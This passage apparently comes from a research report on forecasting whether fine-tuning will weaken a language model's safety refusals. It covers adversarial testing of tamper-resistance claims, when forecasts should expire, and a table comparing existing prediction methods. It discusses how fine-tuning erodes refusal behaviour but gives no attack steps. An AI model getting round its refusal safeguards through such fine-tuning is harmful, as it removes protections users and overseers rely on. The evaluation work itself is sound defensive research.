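Testers should keep these results separate from the random sample, because failures found by searching do not estimate how often ordinary jobs will fail. A search could still find failures when the random sample has none. The useful results of a search are the failure that took the fewest resources to cause and the amount of effort the testers spent searching. If they found none, the developer can report that this much searching found no failures, but can't convert that into a probability that an attacker will fail.

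One confirmed failure within the budget refutes a claim of tamper resistance. If the claim is about most customer jobs, the developer might instead narrow its scope to exclude data similar to the data that caused the failure, then test the narrower forecast on new cases.

### When should a forecast expire?

The scope should specify the exact model version, the training methods and their settings, the kinds of data, the budget, and the requests and limit that define success. It should also specify the languages of the training data and the requests, because both can affect how often a fine-tuned model complies.

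A forecast made for one model should not be treated as valid for a new one, even if the two behave alike. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, had nearly identical refusal scores before DPO but different scores afterwards, so a test of current behaviour can't establish that an old forecast still applies.

A change to the forecasting method should have the same effect, because the old record covers only the old method. Otherwise, a developer could adjust the method after each failure and keep quoting the earlier successes. The developer can use past failures to improve the method, but then has to test the new version on cases that did not guide the changes.

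Fully testing a refusal forecast on each new version of a model is expensive for companies that update their models often. Chen, Lee and colleagues' method was developed on weaker models and still worked fairly well on stronger ones. If a refusal forecast also stayed accurate repeatedly from one version to the next, a smaller test might be enough to renew it. Until someone shows that, each new version needs a full test.

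### How existing methods measure up

The table compares the main methods with the standard. It omits adversarial testing because none of these methods has a published record of outside testers trying to make its forecasts fail.

| Method | Available before training? | Unseen cases | Mechanism check | Behaviour check | Tested probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-type rule | Yes | The main score comes from the runs that illustrate it | None | 93 of 105 runs right, with one failure in 14 cleared pairings | No |
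| Predicted components (Chen and colleagues) | Partly: settings came from finished models | Four tasks in one model for the direct comparison | Found 28–36% of the most important weight matrices | No test of refusal | No |
| Overlap score (Springer and colleagues) | No: needs the finished model's weights | None held back | None of the refusal mechanism itself | Separated most datasets, but not under LoRA | No |
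| Reversion direction | The direction, but not the amount of movement | Measured during runs | Blocking the direction reduced harm | No forecast of harmful compliance | No |
| Similarity to safety data | Yes | New runs on four tasks | None | Small differences | No |
| Risk score from weight changes | Yes | New runs, including other models | None | Ranks examples, but gives no compliance rate | No |
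| Compliance direction | Yes | New runs on parts of two datasets | None of whether the mechanism survives | Ranks examples, but gives no compliance rate | No |
| Perplexity of refusals | Yes | Three settings | None | Rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 | No |
| Frozen probe after 25 steps (Cao and colleagues) | No: needs the start of the run | 40 runs of eight models | Measures a change without testing whether it causes weaker refusal | Separates outcomes within seven of eight models, but not with one threshold for all | No |
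| Forecast from reading the data (Chen, Lee and colleagues) | Yes | New models and datasets together | None | Multiple-choice questions instead of refusals | Yes |

No method meets the whole standard, and they fall short in different ways. Researchers could turn the risk scores and the compliance direction into tested probabilities without a new theory. Chen, Lee and colleagues' results improved little after about 1,000 labelled training cases, which suggests that this work would be manageable for small fine-tuning jobs.

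The mechanistic part is further from being validated than the behavioural part. Only Chen and colleagues' method predicts components, and nobody has tested it on refusal. Even if one of the other methods predicted behaviour perfectly, that would not test a forecast of reuse or replacement.
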